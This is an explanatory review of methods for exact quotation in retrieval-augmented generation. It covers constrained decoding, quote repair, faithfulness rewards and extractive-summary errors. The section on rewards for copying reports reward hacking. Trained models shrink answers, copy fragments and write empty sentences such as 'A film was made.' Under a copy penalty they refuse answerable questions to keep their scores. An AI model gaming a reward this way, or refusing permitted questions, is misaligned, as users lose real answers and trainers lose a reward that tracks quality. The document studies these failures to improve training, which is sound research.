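Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, keep the brackets and use them to switch a constraint on and off. Some of the researchers work at Airbus Protect, and they have aircraft maintenance in mind, where staff must follow approved manuals to the letter. They say they know of no earlier system that combined free text with such a constraint on quotes, but GopherCite had done so four years before. Their version, Constrained Hybrid Decoding, differs mainly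 in allowing quotes anywhere in a sentence and requiring each to be a single continuous span. It works as follows:

1. The model writes freely until it generates an opening bracket.
2. The software finds every token that would continue the quote in at least one source passage. For the first word of a quote, any token in the passages qualifies.
3. It leaves the logits of those tokens and of the closing bracket unchanged, and sets all others to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero. This step is the mask.
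4. The model chooses from the remaining tokens. If it chooses the closing bracket, it can write freely again. Otherwise the software repeats the search and the mask for the next token.

The model cannot end its answer while a quote is open. If a quote reaches the end of a passage and no token can continue it, the software closes the bracket.

To find the permitted tokens quickly, the software builds a suffix tree from the passages before the model starts writing. A suffix is the text from any token to the end, so "closed before starting" and "before starting" are both suffixes of "The valve must be closed before starting". The tree stores all the suffixes and merges their shared beginnings. Every verbatim span is a path from the root, and the branches at the end of that path are the tokens that can come next.

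Suppose a manual contains two instructions:

> The valve must be closed before starting.
>
> The valve must be opened slowly.

A technician asks what to do with the valve before starting, and the model has written "[The valve must be". If each word is one token, the tree has two branches here, so the model can write "closed", "opened" or the closing bracket. The table shows how the mask changes some invented probabilities.

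| Next token | Before the mask (%) | After the mask (%) |
|---|---|---|
| shut | 40 | 0 |
| closed | 30 | 57.7 |
| opened | 20 | 38.5 |
| ] | 2 | 3.8 |
| All other tokens | 8 | 0 |

The permitted tokens had a combined probability of 52%, so renormalizing divides each one's probability by 0.52. The mask removes "shut", a harmless paraphrase, and nearly doubles the probability of "opened". If the model generates "opened", the answer "[The valve must be opened slowly]" is wrong even though it is verbatim. The model could also close the bracket early and write "[The valve must be] opened before starting", which the mask allows because it applies only inside the brackets.

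A quote can also begin or end in the middle of a sentence. From "Do not open the valve", the model could quote "[open the valve]". A developer could prevent this by allowing quotes to start and stop only at sentence boundaries, but quotes would then be harder to fit into the model's own sentences.

### How exact and how useful the quotes were

Signé and colleagues compared three methods on the *SEMQA* examples, two sets of medical questions, and a set about aeronautics and space. One method was Constrained Hybrid Decoding, and another, which they call SEMQA, used the same brackets without a constraint. The third was NEST, from *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (2024), which finds matching text while the model writes and pastes in spans that the model is likely to accept. In the original tests of NEST, between 33.2% and 95.5% of the tokens in an answer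 could be traced to a source, in spans averaging 3.0 to 27.9 tokens.

The table gives averages over the four sets. An exact quote appears word for word in the passages. An exact answer is a quoted span identical to the reference answer, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

| Model and method | Exact quotes (%) | Exact answers (%) | F1 (%) | ROUGE-L (%) | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
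| Llama 3.1 8B: NEST | 96.4 | 4.0 | 23.9 | 42.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: SEMQA | 84.0 | 20.1 | 37.4 | 44.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: constrained | 100.0 | 21.4 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Nemo: NEST | 91.3 | 9.5 | 28.9 | 40.9 | 4.6 |
| Mistral Nemo: SEMQA | 63.9 | 24.1 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Nemo: constrained | 98.5 | 28.4 | 47.3 | 44.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 4B: NEST | 99.0 | 5.3 | 22.7 | 46.6 | 3.1 |
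| Qwen3 4B: SEMQA | 87.1 | 32.8 | 51.6 | 47.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 4B: constrained | 100.0 | 32.6 | 49.2 | 46.1 | 2.9 |

Without the constraint, about one in eight to one in three bracketed quotes were inexact. Mistral Nemo did worst, with only 37.1% of its quotes exact on one of the medical sets. One passage in the aviation set described a test open to "anyone" who wanted to become an air traffic controller, and Qwen3 4B quoted it as "anyone in the general public". These models misquoted far more often than the larger ones in the cancer-trial test by Windisch and colleagues, so the constraint may matter less for the strongest models.

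With the constraint, at least 98.1% of quotes were exact for every model and set. The remaining errors seem to come from the switch to constrained generation. A tokenizer may have a single token for a bracket and the letter after it, such as "[S". When the model generated that token, the software didn't detect the opening bracket, so the mask never took effect. Signé and colleagues suggest adding special tokens for the start and end of a quote. A program could also catch these cases by checking each finished quote against the passages.

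NEST nearly always quoted its sources exactly, but its quotes rarely contained the answer because many of the fragments it copied had little to do with the question. When the answer was 117 planes, it wrote "11 aircraft", copying only the last digit from the source.

The constraint's effect on correctness is less clear. Llama and Mistral gave more exact answers with it than with SEMQA, and Qwen gave about as many, but F1 fell slightly for all three. Much of Mistral's improvement came from a set of multiple-choice medical questions, where exact answers rose from 30.9% to 41.5%. The passages in that set average about five tokens, so the task is closer to picking an option than to quoting from a manual. On the aviation questions, when the researchers added four irrelevant passages to the right one, the constraint reduced Mistral's exact answers from 29.9% to 26.0% and its F1 from 51.6% to 39.0%.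 The other two models' exact answers hardly changed or rose slightly.

When the answer is a short span, a small classifier may be a better choice. DistilBERT, which only marks where a span starts and ends, gave the exact answer to 66.2% of the aviation questions with a single passage, compared with 40.0% for Constrained Hybrid Decoding at its best. DistilBERT had an advantage because it had been trained on an earlier version of the dataset that supplied these questions. It did very poorly on the medical sets and cannot write a sentence around the span.

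Changes in the automatic fluency scores were small and mixed. Compared with SEMQA, average ROUGE-L fell by 0.2 points for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen, and rose by 0.9 for Mistral. BERTScore, which compares meaning, moved in the same directions by one point or less. Mistral's ROUGE-L gain again came from the multiple-choice questions, and its score fell on the other three sets. On the medical questions with free-form answers, where the reference is ordinary prose, ROUGE-L fell for all three models, by 0.6 to 3.4 points. Signé and colleagues had no human ratings of fluency, and the automatic scores could easily miss an awkward join between a quote and the words around it.

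The constraint roughly doubled the time per answer, from 1.3–1.6 seconds with SEMQA to about 3 seconds. Signé and colleagues attribute the delay to the number of quotes, but the length of the passages probably matters too. Constrained answers to the same aviation questions took less than a second with one passage and more than four seconds with five.

Copying can be fast. CopyGen raised average speed from 59 to 901 tokens per second because it can accept many tokens at once. The long random keys raised that average a lot, and on code the speed rose only from 58 to 91. A system could in principle combine this kind of copying with a strict mask, and Signé and colleagues plan to look for a way to do so.

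### Constraining quotes or repairing them afterwards

A developer can also let the model misquote and correct the quote later. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, compared the two approaches in a system called FullCite. After every claim, the model had to give the number of a document and a verbatim quote of 20 to 512 characters. The researchers tried three ways of getting it to do so:

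- **Prompting** only asks for the format and the exact words.
- **Constraint** allows only tokens that fit the format and, inside a quote, the text of the document. If the model fails, it starts the whole answer again, up to three times.
- **Repair** lets the model write the quote freely. A program then replaces an inexact quote with the most similar span in the cited document, provided the two are similar enough.

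The program measures similarity by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. A source passage must score at least 0.7 to replace the model's quote. In one example, a source sentence mentioned "culturally responsible learning environments", but the model's quote had "responsive" instead of "responsible". The two versions share 13 of 15 distinct words, for a score of 0.87, so the program restores the original. According to Yeginbergen and colleagues, the constrained version would have rejected the quote at the wrong word and started again.

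The same document also has a heading that begins "Inclusive and culturally responsive learning environments". A mask like the one in Constrained Hybrid Decoding would therefore have allowed "responsive" and then led the model to continue the heading instead of the sentence being quoted. One early token can commit a constrained model to the wrong passage, whereas repair compares the complete quote with the source.

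But repair can also reverse a meaning. Suppose a model misquotes the valve manual as "The valve must be closed slowly". The misquote and the instruction to close the valve before starting share five of their eight distinct words (a score of 0.63), while the misquote and the instruction to open it slowly share five of seven (0.71). The program would therefore replace the quote with "The valve must be opened slowly". Word overlap treats "opened" and "closed" like any other pair of different words, so a careful system would compare numbers, negations and opposites separately, or show the correction to the model and let it revise the claim.

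Yeginbergen and colleagues tested two open models on general questions (ASQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions from 32 professional and academic fields (ExpertQA). The table gives F1 scores for how well the quotes matched the evidence marked in each dataset.

| Model and questions | Prompting (%) | Constraint (%) | Repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, ASQA | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
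| Qwen3 8B, BioASQ | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, ExpertQA | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ASQA | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, BioASQ | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ExpertQA | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Both methods improved the choice of evidence in five of the six cases, and repair scored higher than constraint every time, though sometimes by very little. The exception was Gemma on biomedical questions, where both methods made the choice of evidence worse by about eight points. Gemma's quotes also became more similar to its claims, so it may have been quoting text that sounded like the claim instead of the evidence that people had marked.

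Some of the improvement on ASQA may come from answering fewer questions. If every attempt failed, the system replied that it could not answer from the documents. It did this for 56.6% of the ASQA questions under the constraint and 41.7% with repair, compared with 0.2% with prompting alone. Some refusals were probably right, since not every document contained explicit evidence. But if the scores leave out refused questions, they compare the methods on different sets of questions. Retrying may not have helped much, because each retry raised the temperature by 0.5 from a starting value of 0.7. The last retry ran at 2.2, where a model's choices are close to random.

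Enforcing the format had a clearer benefit for yes-or-no questions. With prompting alone, the models tended to answer without evidence, and only 35.6% of biomedical yes-or-no answers had a citation. The share rose to 90.4% under the constraint and 91.5% with repair. Each biomedical question came with five documents, but more than 80% of the citations still pointed to the first two, whichever method the system used.

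Two other methods in the comparison sometimes chose better evidence than FullCite. ReClaim, which uses constrained decoding and trains separate models to produce claims and evidence, scored 44.0% on BioASQ with Qwen, compared with FullCite's 24.2%. With Gemma it scored only 10.3%, so its success depends heavily on the model. In the other method, which used no constraint, Gemma wrote the complete answer and a search program then found the sentence in the documents that best matched each claim. This scored 75.1% on ASQA, more than any version of FullCite, but only 16.8% on BioASQ. The sentences it finds are always verbatim, but the model cannot adjust its claims to the evidence because it has already written them.

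## Rewards and penalties for copying and for unsupported paraphrase

Constrained decoding and repair protect only the words inside a quote, not the sentences a model writes around it. To make those sentences more reliable, a developer can train the model by reinforcement learning on a faithfulness reward, the share of an answer's sentences that a support checker accepts. The model writes answers, the checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. But the model can also raise its score by copying more.

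Pham and colleagues show why with a short derivation. Suppose an answer has n sentences, n_c of them copied and n_a authored, and let s_c and s_a be the shares of copied and authored sentences that the checker accepts. The reward R is the number of accepted sentences divided by n:

R = (n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a) / n

If ρ is the share of copied sentences, then n_c / n = ρ and n_a / n = 1 − ρ, so

R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

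If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones, s_c − s_a is positive, and R rises with every sentence the model copies instead of writing. With the error rates from the human labels in RAGTruth (12.2% for authored sentences and 1.9% for copied ones), s_a is 0.878 and s_c is 0.981. Increasing the share of copied sentences from one in five to four in five then raises R from about 0.90 to 0.96, with no improvement in the sentences the model writes itself.

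Across the 131,087 sentences with these labels, the error rate falls gradually from 13.7% in the tenth with the least copied text to 0.6% in the tenth with the most. Similarly, among authored sentences, the checker used in training accepted 74.8% of the third that least resembled any sentence in the passages and 91.4% of the third that most resembled one. Close paraphrases may well contain fewer errors, so this difference need not be a fault in the checker. But it means the reward favours staying close to the source in general, so redefining "copied" would not remove the incentive.

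### What training on the reward does

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 3,689 questions from RAGTruth and ASQA using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each question the model writes eight answers, and the algorithm compares their rewards:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

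If the advantage is positive, training makes every token of the answer more probable. If it is negative, training makes every token less probable.

They also tested two penalties that developers might add. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty lowers the score as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the original model. A copy penalty lowers the score in proportion to the share of copied words. Finally, they trained a version with DPO, marking the answer with the higher reward in each pair as preferred.

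| Training | Reward (%) | Copied words (%) | Words per answer | Exact match (%) | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 45.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 27.6 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 41.8 | 28.5 | 14.7 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 20.2 | 67.4 | 64.5 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 41.8 | 16.9 | 1.7 |

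These results are for ASQA. Exact match is the share of the dataset's short reference answers that appear in the model's answer. A sentence counts as empty if the checker accepts it with only the question as evidence, and the table gives the share of supported authored sentences that are empty.

All four kinds of training raised the reward and lowered exact match. Under plain GRPO, the reward nearly reached its maximum, but the answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and 81.0% of them contained no authored sentence. Llama 3.1 8B raised its reward differently. Its most frequent sentences after training were "A film was made." and "A song was released." It copied only 4.6% of its words and had an exact match of 0.5%, yet it earned a reward of 99.8%, so a model can exploit the reward with little copying.

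The KL penalty kept Qwen's copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. The mathematics of the penalty helps to explain this. If β is its strength and P₀(y) the original probability of an answer y, the best possible trained model has probabilities proportional to

P₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

At β = 0.04, the value used in these experiments, a reward 0.1 higher multiplies an answer's relative probability by e^2.5, or about 12. This factor is the same whether the higher reward comes from exploitation or real improvement, so a stronger penalty would reduce both. Pham and colleagues base this argument on the formula and did not report runs with stronger penalties.

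A worse side effect of the copy penalty was that models refused questions the passages could at least partly answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, a fully copied answer lost 0.071 points of reward, the measured gap between s_c and s_a, so copying no longer had an advantage. But the refusal "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question" copies nothing and usually passes the checker. One model declined 64.5% of questions and still earned a reward of 92.0%, which would have been impossible if refusals had failed the check. Across the study's four models and five question sets, 47.2% of the refusals under the copy penalty were for questions that the passages answered fully or in part, whereas most refusals before training had been justified.

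DPO compares finished answers, and better-supported answers tend to copy more, so the model also learned to copy. It did so even when the two answers in each pair were matched for copying, perhaps because the checker favors close paraphrase.

GRPO adds another problem because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, whether the sentence is good, copied or empty. In samples from the untrained models, Pham and colleagues counted how often GRPO would make each kind of sentence more probable, leaving out those it would not change. It would raise the probability of 75.5% of supported authored sentences that said something new, 72.0% of copied sentences and 58.8% of empty ones. It works much better on unsupported sentences, raising the probability of only 20.7% of them.

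In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss of content, though they did not measure copying. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on financial questions and rewarded only answers without errors. Error-free answers rose from 34.6% to 90.2% of the total, but the answers scored only 39.1% for informativeness compared with those of the original model. On average, only 2.8% of the tokens in an answer were wrong, but GRPO penalized the rest too. BALTO penalizes only the wrong tokens and spreads an equal amount of positive credit over the supported facts in the same answer. This raised informativeness to 57.9%, with 92.5% of answers free of errors. BALTO still loses much of the original content, and it gives a copied fact as much credit as one the model put into its own words.

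Scoring only the final answer can also miss errors in a model's reasoning. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a small reasoning model on questions about news articles. Its answers were faithful 67.4% of the time, but its written reasoning was free of unsupported sentences in only 6.0% of cases. Training that rewards only the answer reinforces unsupported sentences whenever the answer is right. Their method scores each reasoning sentence and, when it detects an unsupported one, has the model restart from the last faithful sentence.

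### Giving credit only to authored sentences

Pham and colleagues propose Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which changes both what GRPO rewards and what it compares. Each sentence has to pass three tests:

1. **Copying.** A sentence earns nothing if it counts as copied.
2. **Emptiness.** It earns nothing if the checker accepts it with the question in place of the passages.
3. **Support.** If the checker's probability of support, p, is above 0.5, the sentence earns 1 − ln p / ln 0.5. Otherwise it earns nothing.

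The credit for support grows with the checker's confidence. A sentence gets 0.26 points at a probability of 0.6, 0.85 at 0.9, and almost the full point at 0.99.

ASC then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight answers:

advantage of a sentence = (its credit − mean credit of all sentences) / standard deviation of all credits

For example, suppose a model writes two answers of three sentences each. In answer A, the passages support all three sentences, but one is copied. In answer B, the passages support two sentences in the model's own words but not the third. No sentence is empty, and the checker is certain about every supported one. GRPO gives answer A a reward of 1 and answer B a reward of 2/3.

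| Sentences | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A: two supported, authored | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| Answer A: one copied | +1.00 | −1.41 |
| Answer B: two supported, authored | −1.00 | +0.71 |
| Answer B: one unsupported | −1.00 | −1.41 |

GRPO makes the copied sentence more probable and two good sentences less probable. It also encourages the model to write less, because deleting the unsupported sentence would raise answer B's reward to 1. Under ASC, a sentence that fails any test always has the lowest advantage in its group. Deleting such a sentence does not change the other sentences' rewards, although it shifts the average they are compared with.

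### Results on four models

The study trained two Qwen and two Llama models on ASQA and RAGTruth. It tested them on new questions from both datasets and on ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA, which it did not use for training. The table gives averages over the five datasets before and after training with ASC.

| Model | Authored sentences without support (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words (%) | Refusals (%) |
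|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7 → 2.9 | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28.1 → 22.2 | 4.9 → 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0 → 5.4 | 2.2 → 3.0 | 29.8 → 24.0 | 5.3 → 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 → 10.9 | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38.0 → 24.8 | 4.7 → 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 → 16.1 | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40.3 → 24.5 | 4.3 → 2.5 |

The error rate of authored sentences fell in all 20 combinations of model and question set, by a median of 38%, and 14 of the reductions were statistically significant. The number of supported authored sentences rose by a median of 46%. Although the models wrote more sentences of their own, the number of unsupported authored sentences per answer fell in 16 combinations and did not rise significantly in any.

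Other rewards sometimes produced a lower error rate than ASC. With Qwen3.5-4B, GRPO with a KL penalty lowered the error rate to 3.1%, but the model declined 43.9% of questions. A reward that scored each sentence only for support produced a slightly lower error rate than ASC on both Llama models, but it increased copying in every combination.

Training reduced unsupported sentences according to both a model judge and human annotators, but the humans found a smaller improvement. The error rates in the table come from Gemma 4 31B, which had no role in training and counted a sentence as unsupported only when it was almost certain. By Gemma's judgments, the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B on ELI5 fell from 27.9% to 17.4%, a cut of 38%. Human annotators checked one authored sentence from each version for 250 of these questions and found that 33.2% were unsupported before training and 24.8% after it,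 a cut of 25%.

Pham and colleagues removed parts of ASC to measure what each contributes. Trained without the copying test, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33.3% of its words, more than before training. Without the emptiness test, the model's error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. When the researchers went back to one advantage per answer, the error rate rose on four of the five sets.

The sentences became more reliable, but the answers as a whole did not clearly improve. Two language models compared the answers from before and after training, and ASC's answers scored 51.0% with one and 49.1% with the other, where 50% is a tie. People preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

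One likely reason is that the additional sentences often do not add what the reader wanted. ASC's answers contained 46% more supported sentences, but the share of the reference answers' key points that they covered rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. For example, one question was about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. According to the passage, the state does not tax winnings from its own lottery but does tax those from elsewhere. The original Qwen3.5-4B wrote that California "does not tax lottery winnings", which is too broad. ASC corrected this but added an unrequested explanation of how the lottery pays out its jackpots over 30 years.

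ASC also makes models too willing to answer, because declining earns no credit. On questions that the original models had rightly declined, ASC's answers scored only 32.3% against the refusals. The emptiness test also makes mistakes. When asked what kind of series Game of Thrones is, one model replied, "The series is a fantasy series." This answers the question, but the test marked it as empty, apparently because the checker accepted a fact that the question did not contain.

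The copying test compares only strings, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. This could have led models to change just enough words to pass, but ASC produced fewer near-copies than the original models in 17 of the 20 combinations. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and most of the competing methods were trained only once per model, so small differences between them mean little.

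### Earlier penalties and rewards in summarization

Summarization researchers first tried to reduce copying because they wanted summaries in new words. See and colleagues had found that their pointer-generator network relied mostly on copying, giving its own vocabulary an average weight of only 0.17 when it generated summaries.

Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks*, penalized candidate summaries whose average vocabulary weight fell below 0.4, without retraining the network. The share of 25-word sequences that matched the article fell from 28.7% to 3.9%, while ROUGE-L fell by only about two points. But ROUGE-L does not measure whether the article supports the summary. One article said that photos of abused detainees "wo n't be made public right away". The network had copied other sentences from that article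 correctly, but under the penalty it wrote that the photos "may have been made public right away", in a summary that Weber and colleagues present as an example of successful condensing.

Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, built the preference for new wording into training. Their reward combined ROUGE-L with a score for novelty:

reward = 0.9 × ROUGE-L + 0.1 × (share of novel three-word sequences × summary length / reference length)

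On CNN/DM, 30.5% of the model's three-word sequences were new, compared with 6.0% for the pointer-generator network and 70.3% for human summaries. The length ratio is meant to stop a model from earning a high novelty score with a very short summary, a bias that *Point-less* (2019) also points out. So shortening an answer to raise a score was a known problem long before the experiments with faithfulness rewards. Neither novelty nor ROUGE-L measures whether new wording is correct, and Dreyer and colleagues later found that factual errors increased when they penalized copying.

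Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, instead rewarded a model for writing summaries that the article supported. An entailment classifier estimated the probability that each finished summary followed from the article. The reward was the logarithm of that probability, combined with a KL penalty that kept the model close to its original version. The table gives results for an 11-billion-parameter model on XSum.

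| Measure | Before the reward | With a weaker KL penalty | With a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the classifier (%) | 63.9 | 94.7 | 83.2 |
| Supported, according to people (%) | 27.3 | 56.6 | 39.0 |
| Copy coverage (%) | 68.9 | 75.0 | 72.1 |
| Copy density | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Length (tokens) | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |

Support as judged by people doubled, while copying rose only a little. People also found the summaries more concise and better at covering the important points. A comparison with FactPEGASUS, Wan and Bansal's model, gives a rough check on how much of this improvement came from copying. A 220-million-parameter version trained with the entailment reward copied less than FactPEGASUS, and the classifier accepted 79.9% of its summaries, compared with 62.0% for FactPEGASUS. But the classifier also supplied the reward, so this comparison favours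 the model trained on it.

Some of the gain came from summaries that gave less information. Roit and colleagues looked at 60 summaries whose classifier label changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as by writing that astronauts had "returned to Earth" rather than that they had landed in Florida. In another experiment, the 220-million-parameter model learned to write summaries half as long as the references.

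The classifier also missed small additions. Of 39 summaries that people rejected after training, 28 contained one, such as a name, a number or a job title. One called a man an ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The classifier accepted most of these additions, so the model could not learn from the reward to leave them out.

It is not certain why copying stayed low here but took over in the experiments by Pham and colleagues. Roit and colleagues suggest that larger models are less likely to exploit a flawed reward, but models with 8 and 9 billion parameters exploited the one in the later experiments. The KL penalty is part of the explanation, since plain GRPO had none. The tasks also differ, since a summarizer trained to write one sentence about an article has no question to decline and less room for empty sentences.

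### Whether copying should earn credit

Copying is still the quickest way to reduce errors across a whole answer. At the rates in RAGTruth's human labels, a model that copies four sentences in five leaves 4.0% of all its sentences unsupported. To do as well, a model that copies one in five would have to cut the error rate of the sentences it words itself by 63%, from 12.2% to about 4.5%. ASC's median cut is much smaller, at 38%. A program can also confirm a copied sentence by comparing strings, which avoids the mistakes that support checkers make. CopyPasteLLM, which was trained on preferred answers consisting largely of copied text, shows that training a model to copy can accompany higher accuracy.

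In some tasks the output should be copied text. *EAGER* (2026) trains models to extract events from documents and rewards them partly for the share of extracted spans that appear verbatim in the input. This discourages invented spans, but it doesn't measure whether the model has identified the right type of event, so it cannot be the only reward.

A reward for copying in an answer has to depend on what the model copies. *GRACE* (2026) uses ROUGE-L to compare the evidence a model gives with reference evidence, and scores the answer separately. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) starts with a reward for a correct answer and adds

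α × overlap with the key evidence − β × overlap with irrelevant text

where α and β set the weights and the overlap counts word sequences in the model's reasoning. A model gains from repeating the passage that matters and loses from repeating the others. Both methods need training questions with the relevant evidence marked, which ASC does not.

The first argument for giving copying no credit is that some questions aren't answered by any single sentence in the passages. ELI5 and ExpertQA contain many such questions, and on these datasets the untrained models copied least and made the most errors. A copied sentence is as reliable as its source, but it doesn't show how well the model combines or explains material. Dreyer and colleagues compare high factuality through copying to a search engine with high precision and low recall. The engine's few results are correct, but it doesn't do the hard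 part of the task.

ASC gives a copied sentence no more credit than an unsupported one, although the unsupported one is far worse for a reader. This pushes the model to reword sentences that are already clear, which can introduce errors such as changing "may" to "should". In the lottery example, the passage's own sentence was about as good an answer as anyone could write. The measured harm is small so far. When copied sentences are also counted, the share of unsupported sentences fell in 18 of the 20 combinations and did not rise significantly in the other two.

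A reward for copying increases the share of all displayed sentences that the source supports, while ASC increases the reliability and number of the sentences a model writes itself. The share of supported sentences is the better target for a clinical guideline, where the exact wording matters and the guideline usually contains an answer to copy. The model's own sentences matter more in an explanation drawn from several documents.

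Pham and colleagues' results cast doubt on their claim that a plain faithfulness reward already suits applications that prefer verbatim quotes. The reward led Qwen3.5-9B to copy fragments that often lacked the answer, and it led Llama 3.1 8B to write that a film was made. A developer who wants quotes would do better to have the model select source lines by number and a program fetch them. Training would then only have to improve the commentary, and a reward like ASC would suit that if it left the fetched quotes out of the score. None of these studies has tested this combination.

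## How exact quotations mislead or fail to prove the claim

Looking up quotes by number guarantees their exact wording, and strictly constraining generation comes close. But the case for copying also assumes that exact wording preserves the original claim, which is only certain if the sentence stays in its original place. When a program moves the sentence, words such as "it", "but" and "as a result" can refer or connect to different text, changing what the sentence claims.

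### Copied sentences with new meanings

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, sort the errors in copied summaries into five types. An invented news item contains the material for all of them:

> Northgate Hospital tested a new patient alarm on two wards last winter. The old alarm stayed in use on the other wards. It missed nine emergencies. The new alarm missed no emergencies. But nurses on the test wards also had fewer patients. Ten nurses left over the winter. As a result, the hospital closed its smallest ward.

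Each extract in the table copies two of these sentences exactly and in order. Coreference is the link between an expression such as "it" and what it refers to, and discourse here means the links between sentences. The last column shows the share of real summaries in which human annotators found each error.

| Error | Two copied sentences | What goes wrong | Summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | Northgate Hospital tested a new patient alarm on two wards last winter. It missed nine emergencies. | "It" now seems to mean the new alarm. | 3.9 |
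| Incomplete coreference | It missed nine emergencies. Ten nurses left over the winter. | Nothing shows what "it" is. | 15.4 |
| Incorrect discourse | Northgate Hospital tested a new patient alarm on two wards last winter. As a result, the hospital closed its smallest ward. | The test now seems to have caused the closure. | 1.1 |
| Incomplete discourse | But nurses on the test wards also had fewer patients. Ten nurses left over the winter. | The result that "but" qualifies is missing. | 10.7 |
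| Other misleading information | Northgate Hospital tested a new patient alarm on two wards last winter. The new alarm missed no emergencies. | Both sentences are true, but without the one about fewer patients the alarm looks better than it should. | 4.9 |

The percentages come from 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems produced for 100 CNN/DM articles. Two annotators read each summary and resolved their disagreements about coreference and discourse together. Whether a summary is misleading in some other way is more subjective, so of the 149 cases that at least one annotator marked as misleading, the study counted only the 79 that both did.

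Overall, 30.3% of the summaries had at least one error, but most of these were incomplete links, which leave the reader unsure without stating anything false. At most 81 summaries, or 5%, contained an incorrect link. Zhang, Wan and Bansal cite an earlier finding that about 30% of abstractive summaries of articles from the same dataset were not supported by their source. That figure is more comparable to the 5% than to the 30.3%, because an incomplete link would not count as unsupported. Copying therefore seems to have prevented most unsupported claims, though not all.

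Some of the real errors were serious. A CNN article reported that climbers leave thousands of pounds of rubbish on Mount Everest, and "that's why" an Indian army team planned an expedition. One system skipped the sentences about rubbish and kept one saying that most climbers fail to reach the top, so the failures seemed to be the reason for the expedition. Another system, which extracted clauses instead of whole sentences, joined the deaths of more than 200 climbers to the words "to clean up the trash". In a summary about a steak-eating contest, the football players and wrestlers seemed to have eaten 13 pounds of meat, but in the article a 124-pound woman ate it and beat them.

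The systems date from 2004 to 2022, most of them from 2018 to 2020, and none is a language model that follows instructions. When a quoted "it" would otherwise refer to nothing, a current model might include the sentence before, so these error rates may not apply to current models. But selecting better content did not prevent the errors. The two systems with the most errors chose the text that best matched a human summary, often from the middle of an article, while the system with the fewest took the first three sentences.

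Support checkers are poorly suited to finding these errors, because every sentence they check appears in the source. FactCC's scores correlated at only 0.11 with the annotators' overall count of errors, DAE's at 0.05 and BERTScore's at 0.37. Zhang, Wan and Bansal built ExtEval to detect errors in copied summaries, and its scores correlated at 0.54. It compares what each pronoun refers to in the summary and in the article, looks for linking words whose neighbouring sentence is missing, and measures differences in sentiment. It still found fewer than half of the incorrect coreferences.

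### Editing a quote so that it stands alone

The usual repair is decontextualisation, which Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, define as rewriting a sentence so that it can be understood on its own, without changing its meaning. For example, "It missed nine emergencies" could become "Northgate Hospital's old alarm missed nine emergencies last winter". They collected examples from Wikipedia and trained models to make these edits.

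The system in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (2024) sorts sentences into those it can rewrite to be clear out of context, those it cannot, and those that are already clear. It changes only the first group, so sentences in the second stay unclear when quoted alone.

*Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) gives a language model the unclear parts of a sentence and related parts of the document, with instructions to work out references and fill in implicit information while staying as close as possible to the original sentence. The method does not treat attribution (who said something) as a link that helps a sentence stand alone, partly because evaluations may penalize the extra words. This could be a poor choice for quotations, since "The alarm never fails" is much weaker evidence if the manufacturer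 said it.

These edits bring back the rewriting that extraction was meant to avoid. The model has to infer what "it" refers to, and a program can no longer find the edited sentence in the source. If the model wrongly inserts "the new alarm", the sentence is fluent but false, and that error is harder to notice than an "it" that refers to nothing.

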